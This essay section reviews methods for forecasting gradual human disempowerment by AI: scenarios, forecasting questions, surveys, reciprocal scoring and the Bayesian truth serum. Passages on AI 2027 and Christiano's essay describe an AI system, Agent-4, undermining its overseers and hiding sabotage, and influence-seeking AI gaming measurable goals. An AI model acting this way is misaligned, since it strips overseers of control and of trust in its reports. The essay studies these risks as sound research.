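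This method does not require a sudden event. In 2020, RAND described four versions of China in 2050, which it called triumphant, ascendant, stagnant and imploding. Scoblic and Tetlock arrange them by the strength of China's economy and its political leadership, both of which can change slowly.

The same method could apply to a democracy that is automating its economy and government. In the illustration below, the two uncertainties are how much work AI takes over and whether voters can still reverse decisions that AI systems make.

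| Future | Signpost | Income for all, paid from taxes on AI | Essential services that can run without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little work automated, decisions reversible | Wages keep pace with GDP | Hard to fund | Expensive and seldom needed |
| Little work automated, decisions irreversible | Officials almost never overrule AI systems, even after proven errors | Little help, since most people still earn wages | Very useful |
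| Most work automated, decisions reversible | Wage taxes shrink, but ministers still cancel AI contracts | Very useful | Useful as a precaution |
| Most work automated, decisions irreversible | Wage taxes shrink and nobody can cancel the contracts | Replaces lost wages but leaves people dependent on the state | Vital, but probably too late to build |

The table gives a reason to build backup services early, since they help in three of the four futures and are hardest to build in the one where people need them most. It doesn't show whether they are worth the money. Deciding that requires at least rough probabilities, because a government that considered the first future 99% likely might reasonably spend little on them.

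*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report, recommends preparing for plausible and serious futures without waiting for agreement on their probabilities. It also recommends deciding in advance which developments should trigger a rethink of the plan, such as AI systems having substantially automated more than half of AI research. This kind of trigger can work for a slow trend, provided someone measures the trend and chooses the threshold.

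### AI 2027 and two accounts of gradual loss

*AI 2027*, published in 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, is the best-known recent AI scenario, and it gives dates for many of its events. It describes a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose AI agents begin to automate AI research in 2027. Within months, the systems progress from superhuman programming to superhuman research and then to superintelligence, while the United States and China race each other. The AI Futures Project, the non-profit behind the scenario, also offers a tabletop exercise in which people act out such a crisis.

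*AI 2027* also describes a slower process, in which OpenBrain becomes a corporation of AI systems under a shrinking number of human managers, who have less and less to do with its decisions. One system, Agent-4, subtly undermines their oversight as it prepares to shape its successor. This is close to gradual disempowerment on the scale of a single company, though it takes months instead of decades.

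Paul Christiano's 2019 essay *What failure looks like* has no timetable. In its first half, AI makes society much better at pursuing goals that are easy to measure, and those goals slowly replace what people want. For example, police might reduce reported crimes by discouraging complaints, and companies might raise profits by manipulating customers. People sense that something is wrong but become less able to correct it. In the second half, AI systems that seek influence have spread through society, and a shock such as a war or a cyberattack could set off a chain of failures after which people never regain control.

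The first half of Christiano's essay raises a problem for any forecast based on official statistics. If police suppress complaints, a question about reported crime will resolve reassuringly while the danger grows. A scenario can alert a question writer to this before anyone chooses an indicator, and the writer might then use an independent survey of crime victims instead of police figures.

*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) describes a scenario set around 2049. "Policy myopia" means attending to visible crises and neglecting less visible structural dangers, which is roughly streetlight bias in government. In the scenario, AI systems that select information to hold people's attention make each new crisis seem more urgent than slow problems. Governments keep moving money and experts from prevention to emergencies until they lose the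 ability to plan ahead. AI systems keep applying the values people gave them decades earlier. Elections continue, but representatives mostly approve what the systems recommend.

Sahoo models people's capacity to challenge AI decisions, *C*, with an equation that amounts to:

C(next year) = C(this year) × (1 − δ × D − α × U)

*D* is the share of decisions that institutions delegate to AI, and *U* is 1 in a year when they leave their human capacity unused and 0 otherwise. Sahoo sets δ at 8% and α at 9%. If institutions delegated every decision and left their human capacity unused, that capacity would shrink by 17% a year, to about 16% of its original level after ten years.

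Sahoo reports that the simulated institutions pass the point of no return in 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 years with standard safeguards. Those figures are not much use as forecasts. The equation has no term for hiring or training people, so capacity can stay level or fall but never rise. The evidence for the decay rates is also weak. Sahoo cites *No temporal decay in verbal short-term memory* as one of the sources for how quickly unused skills fade.

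Sahoo's list of observable signs is more useful. It includes how often people challenge AI recommendations, how long policy experts stay in jobs devoted to prevention, and whether government departments can coordinate without AI. A question writer could turn the first two into numerical questions fairly easily if governments published the figures.

Compared with *AI 2027*, both accounts are hard to prove wrong. A reader in 2028 can check whether AI took over most mental work on schedule, but no single year's events would count against Christiano's account. *Why do we need social singularity?* raises the further objection that gradual scenarios usually include feedback that worsens the decline but none that slows it. Strikes, protest movements and political conflict hardly appear in them. The critique suggests that the expectation of powerful AI alone could cause sudden social upheaval before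 the technology arrives.

That objection applies more to single-path stories than to scenario planning itself. A planner can add one branch in which unions block automation in public services and another in which they fail to, then look for signposts that distinguish the two. The added branches would also make the gradual account easier to test.

### Sixteen questions about AI 2027

Metaculus has turned parts of *AI 2027* into a series of forecasting questions. ChristianWilliams (2025) announced the series in *Forecast AI 2027* on 12 June 2025 and thanked the scenario's creators for helping with the questions. The announcement describes milestones in AI capabilities, the geopolitical race and growing government oversight. It also invites suggestions for parts of the scenario that the series doesn't cover. Metaculus lists 16 questions in the series.

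The gradual storyline about OpenBrain's managers fits none of the three areas, and neither do the signs that its AI systems have developed aims of their own. Forecasting questions about either would be hard to resolve. Managers can keep their titles and sign documents long after they have stopped making real decisions. If Agent-4 succeeded in hiding its sabotage, a judge would have no evidence for resolving a question about it as "yes", even if the forecast was accurate.

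Part of the slow strand could still become a forecasting question, such as what share of code changes at a leading AI company reach its main systems without a person reading them. This question would miss much of what the story is about, and the company would have to publish the figure, but forecasters could at least track one form of declining oversight.

Manifold has a looser version, *Which "AI 2027" predictions will be right by Late 2026?* At one point, traders gave a 70% chance to the scenario's forecast that OpenBrain's annual revenue would be $45 billion in 2026, and a 9% chance to China nationalising AI research. The market's creator promised to avoid claims that nobody could resolve accurately, but the market includes a change in the "mainstream narrative" about AI, from doubting the hype to accepting AI as the next big thing. Traders put that at 62%. At least one question writer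 therefore accepted a gradual change in opinion, despite its vagueness.

Metaculus has a series of questions on *AI 2027* and a four-question series named after *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner that also forecast very rapid AI progress. None of the 41 series on the same list is named after an account of gradual loss. Fame probably explains part of the difference, but a scenario that already includes dates is also much easier to turn into questions.

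### Joining scenarios to forecasts

Scoblic and Tetlock think scenarios and forecasts can correct each other's weaknesses. Scenarios allow so many futures that a policymaker may not know which to prepare for. Forecasts can be precise, but they usually cover only a small part of the future, and even the best forecasters get closer to random guessing when they look three to five years ahead. A forecasting question must also pass the "clairvoyance test", which requires that someone who could see the future be able to answer it without asking what it means. "Will I fall in love?" fails, but "Will I marry Jane Smith by this time next year?" passes.

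They propose attaching a cluster of short-term questions to each scenario. For a triumphant China, the questions might include whether its economy grows by more than 10% in 2023, whether it takes control of a disputed island, and when its international television network overtakes Voice of America among African audiences. A rise in the forecast for the island from 10% to 20% would be immediately useful to the US Navy. If all the forecasts in the cluster moved in the same direction, the government might reconsider its wider strategy before any of the events happened.

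This arrangement suits gradual disempowerment because only the signposts have to pass the clairvoyance test. As with the root of a conditional tree, no judge has to resolve the final outcome.

Someone still has to judge how strongly each signpost supports the scenario. Suppose a planner gives a disempowerment scenario a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9. Three signposts appear, each twice as likely if the scenario is coming true as if it isn't. If they are independent, the odds double three times, to 8 to 9, and the probability rises to 47%. If all three result from the same investment boom, they might count as only one piece of evidence, and the odds would double once, to 2 to 9, or 18%.

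Tetlock and Scoblic's *Can We Reconcile Narrativist and Probabilistic Modes of Thinking?* (2021) responds to several forecasting specialists who doubted that the combination would work where uncertainty is too deep for meaningful probabilities. For disempowerment, the planner's "twice as likely" is as much a guess as the correlations in a cluster of indicators, but stating it as a number lets other people dispute it.

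RAND and Metaculus have since developed a similar procedure. In *Integrated Strategic Forecasting*, Agachi, Pasternak Jørgensen and Hickman break scenarios into driving forces and then into observable signals. They turn the signals into forecasting questions and choose among the questions by value of information. They revise the scenarios as forecasts change, especially when a question resolves in a way that contradicts an important assumption.

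Slow harms can still be lost when signals are turned into questions. A careful organiser could prevent this by listing the signals that nobody has managed to turn into questions and reviewing the list whenever the scenarios change. The harder problem may be keeping the work going, because a thirty-year scenario needs an organisation that will still be comparing it with events long after its first sponsors have left. RAND says its Forecasting Initiative, which produced the method and was a successor to CSET's Foretell, has closed.

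### Catastrophes for underwriters to price

Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) also propose, in *Dark Speculation*, that one group write detailed scenarios of AI catastrophes and that insurance underwriters estimate how likely each one is and how much it would cost. An agency would combine the estimates, publish them with the scenario, and repeat the process with a new one. Carpenter and colleagues hope to counter the tendency to assume that the worst past event is the worst that can happen.

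Their model is an existing exercise in which the US government asks insurers to price imaginary terrorist attacks. In one, a car bomb explodes on a named street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday, and the wind carries radioactive caesium about 10 kilometres. Insurers estimate property damage, lost business and injured workers' medical costs. No such attack has ever happened, but the scenario is specific enough for insurers to work out which of their customers it would affect.

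If underwriters estimated that an AI attack on a power grid had a 0.5% chance of happening each year and would cost $40 billion, its expected cost would be $200 million a year. An analyst with only a 30% chance of thinking of the attack unaided would, on average, leave out $140 million of that.

Carpenter and colleagues argue that keeping writers and underwriters separate could also reduce both exaggerated fears and complacency. Writers may become attached to a frightening story, whereas underwriters can decide that it is almost impossible. But underwriters who price an event that never happens have no outcome to correct their estimates against, so those estimates may remain poor.

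The design does not handle gradual disempowerment in its present form. Carpenter and colleagues represent the changing value at risk as:

X(t) = αt + σw(t) − ΣZ

The term αt is a steady trend, σw(t) is small random variation, and ΣZ is the sum of losses from sudden catastrophes. Underwriters estimate only ΣZ. Carpenter and colleagues state that the procedure ignores slowly changing risk "by intention and assumption". If AI weakened institutions at a steady cost of $10 billion a year, the estimate would omit the resulting $300 billion loss over thirty years. It would still include the full $6 billion expected cost of the attack on the grid over the same period.

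Insurers price some slow changes. Pension insurers can estimate what they will lose if people live longer than expected, because each extra year of life has a definite cost to them. A loss of political influence has no such price, and it doesn't happen on a particular day that could trigger a claim. GDP might even rise as people lost influence, so an underwriter who measured the change in dollars could record a gain.

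A contract could instead pay out when workers' share of national income fell below 40%. The underwriters could price this, but it would turn the trend back into a discrete event. It would be more promising to let the writers describe slow losses and have a separate panel judge their severity without using money.

Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that their writers might prefer overdramatic events, and they recommend diverse teams and audits. Those measures could produce more stories about slow harms, but forecasters would still leave them out when assigning probabilities.

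### What detail does to judgment

Scenarios can also make people worse at estimating probabilities. In July 1982, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman questioned 115 people, most of them professional analysts, at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would then be suspended. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together.

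Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction fallacy. The invasion gave people a reason for the suspension, so the longer story seemed more believable even though the extra condition made it less likely. Some of McCaslin and colleagues' respondents made the same mistake when their answers implied that a warning sign and extinction together were more likely than extinction alone.

In a related effect, people tend to give a higher total when they estimate the parts of an outcome separately. In a 1994 paper, Tversky and Derek Koehler reported asking Stanford students about the causes of death in the United States. Students who judged natural causes as a single category gave an average of 58%. Others judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and their averages added up to 73%. For unnatural causes, the total rose from 32% to 53%.

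Listing specific causes raised both estimates. Because roughly nine in ten American deaths are natural, this brought the estimate for natural deaths closer to the truth and moved the estimate for unnatural deaths further away. A detailed scenario of gradual disempowerment might therefore correct an underestimate or create an overestimate, and forecasters couldn't tell which from the increase alone.

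Tetlock found that experts were vulnerable too. In a 2005 book on political judgment, he described asking specialists to consider detailed scenarios for the futures of Canada and Japan. The probabilities they assigned to the alternatives often added up to more than 100%. The open-minded experts who usually forecast best were especially susceptible, apparently because they could imagine so many ways each future could happen.

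There is less evidence that scenarios improve decisions. Scoblic and Tetlock note that critics point to a lack of consistent evidence for the benefits planners claim. fp21's *How to Predict the Future in Foreign Policy*, a review of forecasting and foresight methods, describes much of the research as immature. Planners can reply that they want to help people notice more possibilities, and that a test of accuracy may not measure this. But anyone who uses a scenario to choose a budget relies on some estimate of how likely the scenario is, even if nobody writes the estimate down.

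Readers can check a long scenario by multiplying the probabilities of its steps. If a path to disempowerment has five steps, and each has an 80% chance once the previous one has happened, the whole path has only a 33% chance (0.8⁵). However, there may be other paths to the same outcome. With three independent paths of this kind, the chance that at least one is completed is about 70%. Someone who reads one vivid scenario may therefore overestimate the chance of that path and still underestimate the chance of the outcome.

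An organiser can limit these errors by asking for probabilities across a full set of futures that must add up to 100%. The organiser should also describe sudden and gradual outcomes in the same amount of detail. Forecasters who see "cyberattack, engineered pandemic or military accident" beside the single phrase "loss of influence" may give the sudden harms too much probability because of the wording.

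### Whether vivid stories favour sudden events

There is some historical evidence that scenarios can also overemphasize sudden catastrophes. Montgomery and Nelson cite the neuroscientist Nancy Kanwisher's observation that 90% of RAND's nuclear war scenarios in 1960 began with a surprise attack on the United States, a very unlikely way for a war to start. The emphasis mattered because fear of surprise attack encouraged planners to keep weapons ready for immediate launch, which increased the danger of an accidental war.

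Montgomery and Nelson also warn that frightening stories can make people neglect probability altogether and pay less attention to ordinary dangers. A thirty-year decline may lack the victims, culprit and moment of crisis that a sudden disaster has. RAND's 2026 report recommends preparing for a wide range of AI futures, but it makes the point by comparison with two sudden events, a Taiwan crisis and an attack like that of 11 September 2001. All four example categories in *Dark Speculation* are also sudden: disrupted infrastructure, failing energy systems, biological attacks and military escalation.

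None of this evidence separates the effect of suddenness from the effects of fear, fame or funders' interests. RAND's four scenarios for China are slow and easy to remember, and Christiano's essay became influential without giving any dates. The experiments on detail also give no reason to think that a story must be sudden to inflate probabilities. A slow story with named people and plausible causes could inflate them just as much.

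Researchers could test this by writing a sudden and a gradual AI scenario of equal length, with the same number of steps and an equally bad ending. They would also write a one-sentence version of each, and show each forecaster only one of the four. If the added detail raised estimates for the sudden outcome more than for the gradual one, vividness would tilt forecasts towards sudden events. If it raised both equally, the imbalance would come from which scenarios people choose to write.

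Sponsors can influence that choice without waiting for the experiment. Montgomery and Nelson observe that government agencies often ask futurists to explore particular scenarios, and that the resulting predictions lean towards those scenarios. An agency that commissions four AI scenarios could require at least one in which no emergency occurs.

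## Eliciting judgments that no event will settle

An agency that commissions a scenario involving no emergency will probably want to know how likely the scenario is. No later event will cleanly settle the question, but researchers can still ask people for a probability. They can leave the answers ungraded (unscored elicitation) or grade people on how well they predict each other's answers (intersubjective scoring).

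### Asking about gradual loss directly

In August 2020, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett sent a survey to 135 AI safety and governance researchers, and 75 replied. The results came out in 2021. Respondents had to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, then divide 100% between "other" and five scenarios:

- one hostile AI system quickly becomes able to take over the world
- several AI systems seek influence, then fail catastrophically, and people die out or lose all influence
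- AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people care about, and people permanently lose some influence
- AI makes a war between humans far worse
- people deliberately misuse AI

The third scenario comes from the first half of Christiano's essay and is the closest to gradual disempowerment. The median answer for each of the five scenarios was between 10% and 12.5%, and the median for "other" was 20%. So more than four years before Kulveit and colleagues published their paper, specialists considered the gradual path, when asked about it directly, about as likely as the hostile superintelligence that had dominated earlier writing.

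Respondents disagreed a lot, which the medians don't show. Every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more, and 96% of respondents gave at least one scenario 10% or less. Respondents' median self-rated confidence was 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

The percentages are also conditional on a catastrophe occurring. A respondent who put the chance of any AI catastrophe at 10% and assigned 12% of that to the gradual path would give that path a 1.2% chance overall. The gradual scenario was also easier to meet than the second, since it only required people to lose "some" influence.

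### Extinction or disempowerment in one question

AI Impacts, a research organisation in Berkeley, surveyed a much larger group in October 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the answers of 2,778 researchers who had recently published at leading AI venues. One question was about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and each respondent saw at most one of its three versions.

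| Version | Respondents | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause it | 1,321 | 16.2% | 5% |
| Future AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 14.4% | 5% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 661 | 19.4% | 10% |

The joint wording lets forecasters include an outcome that death counts miss, a world of powerless survivors. But it also hides how likely they think each outcome is. Suppose one researcher gives extinction 4.9% and disempowerment 0.1%, and another gives the reverse. Both answer 5%, and readers can't tell them apart. It is also unclear whether a comfortable society that slowly lost its power would count as "similarly" severe.

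The third version also got the highest probability, though it should have got the lowest or at most tied with the first, because losing control of AI is only one way in which AI advances could cause such an outcome. Different people answered each version, but the samples are large enough that chance is an unlikely explanation. Naming a mechanism seems to have made the outcome easier to imagine, much as mentioning the invasion of Poland did for the analysts in Istanbul.

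A separate part of the survey asked 1,345 researchers how much concern various AI scenarios deserve over the next thirty years. Of these, 73% were substantially or extremely concerned about authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations, the same share as for dangerous groups using AI to make tools such as engineered viruses. The share was 79% for large-scale manipulation of public opinion and 71% for worsening economic inequality. These researchers evidently did not regard slow political and economic harms as minor. As Grace and colleagues point out, though, a scenario could be concerning because it is likely, because it would be disastrous, or both, so the ratings can't be turned into probabilities.

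Newer surveys isolate gradual loss of control only slightly better. The 2026 Summit survey also combined extinction with disempowerment in its main question. Saeri and colleagues asked about concentration of power on its own, but a deliberate seizure of power would also count. An organiser could separate the outcomes by asking for probabilities, adding up to 100%, of extinction, a sudden loss of control that people survive, a gradual loss of control that nobody planned, and none of these.

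### What ungraded answers lack

Small changes in wording can shift forecasts by decades. AI Impacts asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others when machines would be able to do every occupation. The combined forecasts reached a 50% chance in 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations, even though an occupation is roughly a set of tasks. On the tasks question, the forecast reached 50% after 17 years among researchers who named a year for a given probability, and after 34 years among those who named a probability for a given year.

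In a third approach, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), in the journal version of the paper, asked researchers how far their own area had come towards human-level performance since they joined it. Extending that progress at the same rate gave a different date again, a median of 19 more years.

The effect can be far larger for small probabilities. In *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), Yarrow Bouchard cites the same institute's earlier survey on human extinction by 2100. People who answered in percentages gave a median of 5%. People who answered as "1 in X", after seeing the odds of rare events such as a lightning strike, gave a median of 1 in 15 million, which is lower by a factor of 750,000.

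Wording affects scored forecasts too, but their organisers can eventually check which version produced better answers. Grace and colleagues don't know which of their framings is more accurate. Events may eventually settle this for the automation of tasks, but probably never will for disempowerment, so an organiser can only ask about it in several ways and publish the spread of answers.

Without outcomes, forecasters cannot build track records, so readers have to rely on credentials. Respondents also face no scoring penalty for leaving their terms unclear. One may take "disempowerment" to mean rule by machines, and another may take it to mean mass unemployment.

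Survey results depend heavily on who answers. Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* describes a survey from 2012 to 2014 in which people in speculative fields such as the philosophy of AI put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at about 20%, while technical AI researchers put it at about 7%. People who find the subject silly may also ignore the survey. Only 15% of the researchers whom AI Impacts contacted in 2023 took part. Most groups responded at similar rates, which is reassuring, but the worried members of each group may still have been keener to reply.

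People are not as purely self-interested as theory might assume when nobody is checking their answers. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, argues formally that a purely self-interested respondent won't think if thinking takes any effort and accuracy earns nothing. But Lehmann also describes an experiment in which participants only had to report a signal they had seen, and those on flat pay were more truthful than those whose pay depended on matching others. The second group had quickly learned to coordinate on false answers that earned more.

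For gradual harms, the reasons respondents give in an unscored survey may be more useful than their numbers. In the 2020 survey, "other scenarios" had the highest median, and most of the scenarios that respondents described in their comments had never appeared in public. Tournament organisers can't ask about a danger they haven't heard of. An open question takes little effort to add, and scenario writers could use the answers, or forecasters could turn them into signposts for a later set of forecasts.

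### Grading forecasters against each other

Intersubjective scoring tries to restore the incentive to think hard. In the version known as reciprocal scoring, forecasters earn money by predicting the forecasts of another capable group. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, propose roughly this procedure:

1. An organiser recruits forecasters who have done well on questions that resolved.
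2. The organiser divides them into two teams that can't communicate with each other.
3. The members of each team research the question, discuss it among themselves and submit individual forecasts.
4. The organiser finds the median forecast of each team.
5. Forecasters earn more the smaller the squared gap between their own forecast and the other team's median.

If Team B's median forecast for permanent disempowerment by 2100 is 6%, a member of Team A who said 8% learns within days that their squared gap from that median is 4, and one who said 16% learns that theirs is 100.

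It isn't obvious why anyone would answer honestly. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century and win a prize only if their answers match. They could all say zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Each is an equilibrium, meaning nobody can gain by changing only their own answer.

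The lazy equilibria disappear if Bob and Charlie know that at least one person in the tournament, Anna, always works hard, if the prize is worth the effort, and if everyone expects people who work hard to arrive at the same answer. Bob and Charlie can then match Anna only by doing the work themselves.

The expectation of agreement is the weak point for AI risk. In the adversarial collaboration, people who had spent weeks on the subject ended with medians of 20% and 0.12%. A formula shows what happens to a forecaster who doesn't expect others to agree. Suppose someone cares about being right, with weight α, and about the prize, with weight π. If squared error measures both, the best forecast is:

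f = (α × own estimate + π × expected forecast of the others) / (α + π)

If the forecaster expects the others to reach the same estimate, the two terms are equal and the forecaster loses nothing by being honest. But suppose an economist has found what seems like a good argument that disempowerment has a 20% chance, and expects the other team to say 3%. If the prize matters four times as much as the truth, the economist's best forecast to submit is (20 + 4 × 3) / 5 = 6.4%, which hides most of the disagreement with the other team.

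Karger and colleagues recognise this problem and recommend large teams. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, there is only a 0.5% chance that they all miss it (0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.005). Large teams work for a fact that anyone would accept on seeing it, but help much less with a disputed argument, which the other team may have read and rejected. To discourage laziness and cheating, the paper suggests keeping team membership anonymous, requiring visible contributions to the discussion and using more than two teams.

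### How well reciprocal scoring works

Karger and colleagues first tried the method on questions that events would settle. In June 2021, 1,284 people recruited online forecast ten outcomes for the end of the month, on subjects including COVID-19 cases, the weather and oil prices. The researchers randomly assigned each person to be told that $100 prizes would go to the five people with the best Brier scores, the five whose forecasts were closest to those of a panel of superforecasters, or five people drawn at random.

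| Incentive | Error of central estimate | Error across the whole range | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random prize) | −0.34 | −0.32 | 37 minutes |
| Matching superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 | 44 minutes |
| Matching the outcome | −0.53 | −0.61 | 41 minutes |

The errors are medians on a scale where zero is the average error of the unscored group, and lower is better. Reciprocal scoring and outcome-based scoring both beat no scoring. Reciprocal scoring did as well as outcome-based scoring on the central estimates and slightly worse on the whole range (p = .03).

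This is good evidence that people will work for an intersubjective prize, but weaker evidence for the method in the five steps above. As Lehmann points out, the participants were predicting superforecasters, whom they probably expected to be close to the truth, rather than a group like their own. Experienced forecasters might also be better at colluding, and experts might withhold information they doubted the reference group had. However, Lehmann reports a later study by Atanasov and colleagues in which a similar method improved forecasts of unlikely events about as much as Brier scoring did.

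The second study used two real teams, each with about a dozen proven forecasters. In the summer of 2020, they spent two weeks estimating how many Americans COVID-19 would kill that year and the next, and how 13 policies or combinations of policies would change the toll. The teams never communicated, yet they ranked the policies very similarly (a rank correlation of 0.83 for 2020). Both put masks combined with a three-week stay-at-home order first and a $20 billion vaccine prize near the bottom.

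The forecasts of the death toll itself were much too low. The combined median for 2020 was 280,000, but the United States reported just under 379,000. That total was still near the forecasters' 75th percentile. The median for 2021 was about 110,000, but the country had already passed 316,000 by the end of September, almost three times the forecast.

A little algebra shows why the scores gave no warning. Write θ for the truth, *b* for an error that both teams share, and *e*₁ and *e*₂ for the errors peculiar to each team. The medians are θ + *b* + *e*₁ and θ + *b* + *e*₂, and the gap between them is:

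(θ + b + e₁) − (θ + b + e₂) = e₁ − e₂

The shared error cancels out, so reciprocal scoring can't detect it, however large it is. For gradual disempowerment, *b* could include streetlight bias. If both teams had learned to forecast by working on elections, wars and epidemics, they might underestimate slow change by the same amount and still win their prizes.

In an anonymous survey afterwards, 12 of 19 forecasters said they had always reported their exact beliefs. The other seven said they had sometimes reported something else, and estimated the average difference at only 15%.

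The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament also asked participants to predict one another's forecasts. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*, the fifth of superforecasters who did so most accurately put the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 at 0.4%, compared with 7% for the least accurate fifth. Among experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%. The paper suggests that people with lower forecasts plausibly understood their opponents' arguments best.

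A less flattering explanation is that people tend to assume others think as they do. Someone whose own view is close to the average will then predict the average well without understanding other people, while someone who says 32% will predict it badly. The result would look the same whether the low forecasters were right, wrong, or merely typical.

Reciprocal scoring can still help with gradual harms. It gives people a reason to read about disempowerment for a week instead of guessing in a minute, and it soon shows whether two independent teams reach similar views. In their 2022 paper on existential risk, Karger and colleagues recommend "shadowing", or pairing every long-run question with a reciprocal one. An organiser could do this for a question about workers' share of income in 2040, then learn in 2040 whether the people who were good at predicting their colleagues' forecasts were also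 good at predicting the actual share.

### A truth serum

Another intersubjective method aims at honesty more than accuracy. Drazen Prelec proposed the Bayesian truth serum in 2004 for questions where nobody can look up the answer. Respondents choose an answer and also predict what share of people will choose each one. With equal weight on both parts, a person who chooses answer *k* scores:

log₂(x̄ₖ / ȳₖ) + Σⱼ x̄ⱼ × log₂(yⱼ / x̄ⱼ)

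Here x̄ is the share of people who chose an answer, ȳ is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions of that share, and *y* is the respondent's own prediction. The first part rewards answers that are more common than people predicted. The second part penalizes bad predictions and is zero at best.

Suppose 100 officials say whether they could still do their jobs properly if their department switched off its AI systems. Thirty say "no" and predict that 35% of their colleagues will say the same. Seventy say "yes" and predict that 15% will say "no". The geometric means of the predictions are 19.3% for "no" and 78.4% for "yes".

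| | Officials who say "no" | Officials who say "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Surprise, log₂(x̄ₖ / ȳₖ) | log₂(0.30 / 0.193) = 0.633 | log₂(0.70 / 0.784) = −0.164 |
| Penalty for prediction | −0.008 | −0.104 |
| **Score** | **0.625** | **−0.268** |

The awkward answer, "no", scores higher because it is more common than the group expected. An official who can't manage without AI takes this as a sign that others can't either, and expects colleagues who can manage to underestimate how many can't. The official should therefore expect "no" to be more common than the group predicts, so answering honestly maximises the expected score.

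That reasoning needs strong assumptions. Everyone must start with the same beliefs about how opinions are distributed and draw the same conclusions from their own experience. There must be many respondents, and they must choose from fixed answers instead of giving probabilities. They must also expect the others to be honest, because some dishonest equilibria reward respondents at least as well. Lehmann observes that real respondents often start from very different beliefs, and that no study has reported checking this assumption, even though the method makes that easy.

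Evidence for the serum itself is thin, because most studies don't explain the formula and only tell people that honest answers will earn the most. Lehmann calls this the "intimidation method" and finds that it works quite reliably. In one experiment, people asked hypothetically said they would give 77% of their earnings to charity, whereas people who actually had to pay gave 44%. A third group, also asked hypothetically but told that honest answers would earn the most, said 47%. But the promise isn't strictly true, and people may stop believing it if researchers use it too often. Lehmann reviewed more than 25 methods of this general kind and does not yet recommend any of them for science, policy or business.

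The serum seems more promising for collecting present-day indicators of gradual disempowerment that governments don't publish than for forecasting where current trends will lead. The officials know from experience whether they could work without AI, but may be embarrassed to admit that they couldn't. Nobody has comparable knowledge of the year 2100, so even honest answers about it would be guesses, and the formula would reward a popular mistake if it was more popular than people expected.

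### The panel that predicted itself

Readers can easily misunderstand an intersubjective question, as the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, LEAP, shows. In its first wave, panelists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030, then forecast what percentage of the panel would, at that time, choose each description as the best match for reality. On average, experts answered 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow. The institute's report and announcement presented these figures as the chance of each scenario.

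In November 2025, Bouchard objected that a share of votes isn't a probability. If a model predicts that a candidate will win 55% of the vote, the candidate's chance of winning might be 70% or 90%, but it is certainly not 55%. The blogger titotal worked through the problem in more detail, and distinguished three questions that the report had mixed up:

- How likely is rapid progress?
- How likely is it that "rapid" will be the panel's most common answer?
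- What share of the panel will answer "rapid"?

The institute had asked the last one, described the second in a footnote and reported the results as answers to the first.

The difference can be large. Let *p* be a forecaster's probability of rapid progress, *a* the share of panelists who would say "rapid" if it happened, and *b* the share who would say so if it didn't. The expected share is:

S = p × a + (1 − p) × b

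With *p* = 23%, *a* = 90% and *b* = 20%, *S* is about 36%. This is the best answer because the institute grades by squared error. If it graded by absolute error, the best answer would be 20%, the more likely of the two shares. Few people would work this out in the middle of a long survey, and one superforecaster on the panel admitted misreading the question.

Solving the formula for *p* gives *p* = (*S* − *b*) / (*a* − *b*). The next table shows what a forecaster who answered 23% might believe about rapid progress, under three invented assumptions about the panel.

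| Would say "rapid" if it happened | Would say "rapid" if it didn't | Implied chance of rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 90% | 5% | 21% |
| 90% | 20% | 4% |

The published figure equals the probability only if the panel never makes a mistake. Some panelists probably answered a different question from the one they were asked, so no formula can recover what the group believed.

The institute accepted the criticism and changed the report to show that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose "rapid". Its researchers defended the design because they wanted a question they could score, and nobody can score opinions about which scenario came true when people may still disagree in 2030. They trust the panel's collective verdict more than any one member's, and a panelist who will say "rapid" whatever happens can still make a useful prediction of what the others will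 say. They also said the mistake didn't affect the report's main findings. Titotal agreed that it didn't invalidate the rest of the report, but thought it mattered because this was one of the few questions about AI progress as a whole.

Bouchard also complained that even the slow scenario assumed a lot of progress and might have pulled people's answers upwards. One of the report's authors replied that some people thought the slow scenario had already happened. If informed people can't agree on which description fits the present, they may not agree in 2030 either, in which case *a* and *b* will be further from 100% and 0%.

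Disempowerment is harder still to assess with a future panel, because it could also damage the panel's judgment. Suppose an organiser asks what share of a panel in 2050 will say that people have lost meaningful influence. A forecaster gives disempowerment a 20% chance, and expects only 30% of the panel to notice it if it happens and 10% to report it falsely if it does not. The expected share is 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 10% = 14%. If the forecaster expected only 10% to notice, the expected share would be 10% whatever the probability of disempowerment, and the answer would contain no information about that probability.

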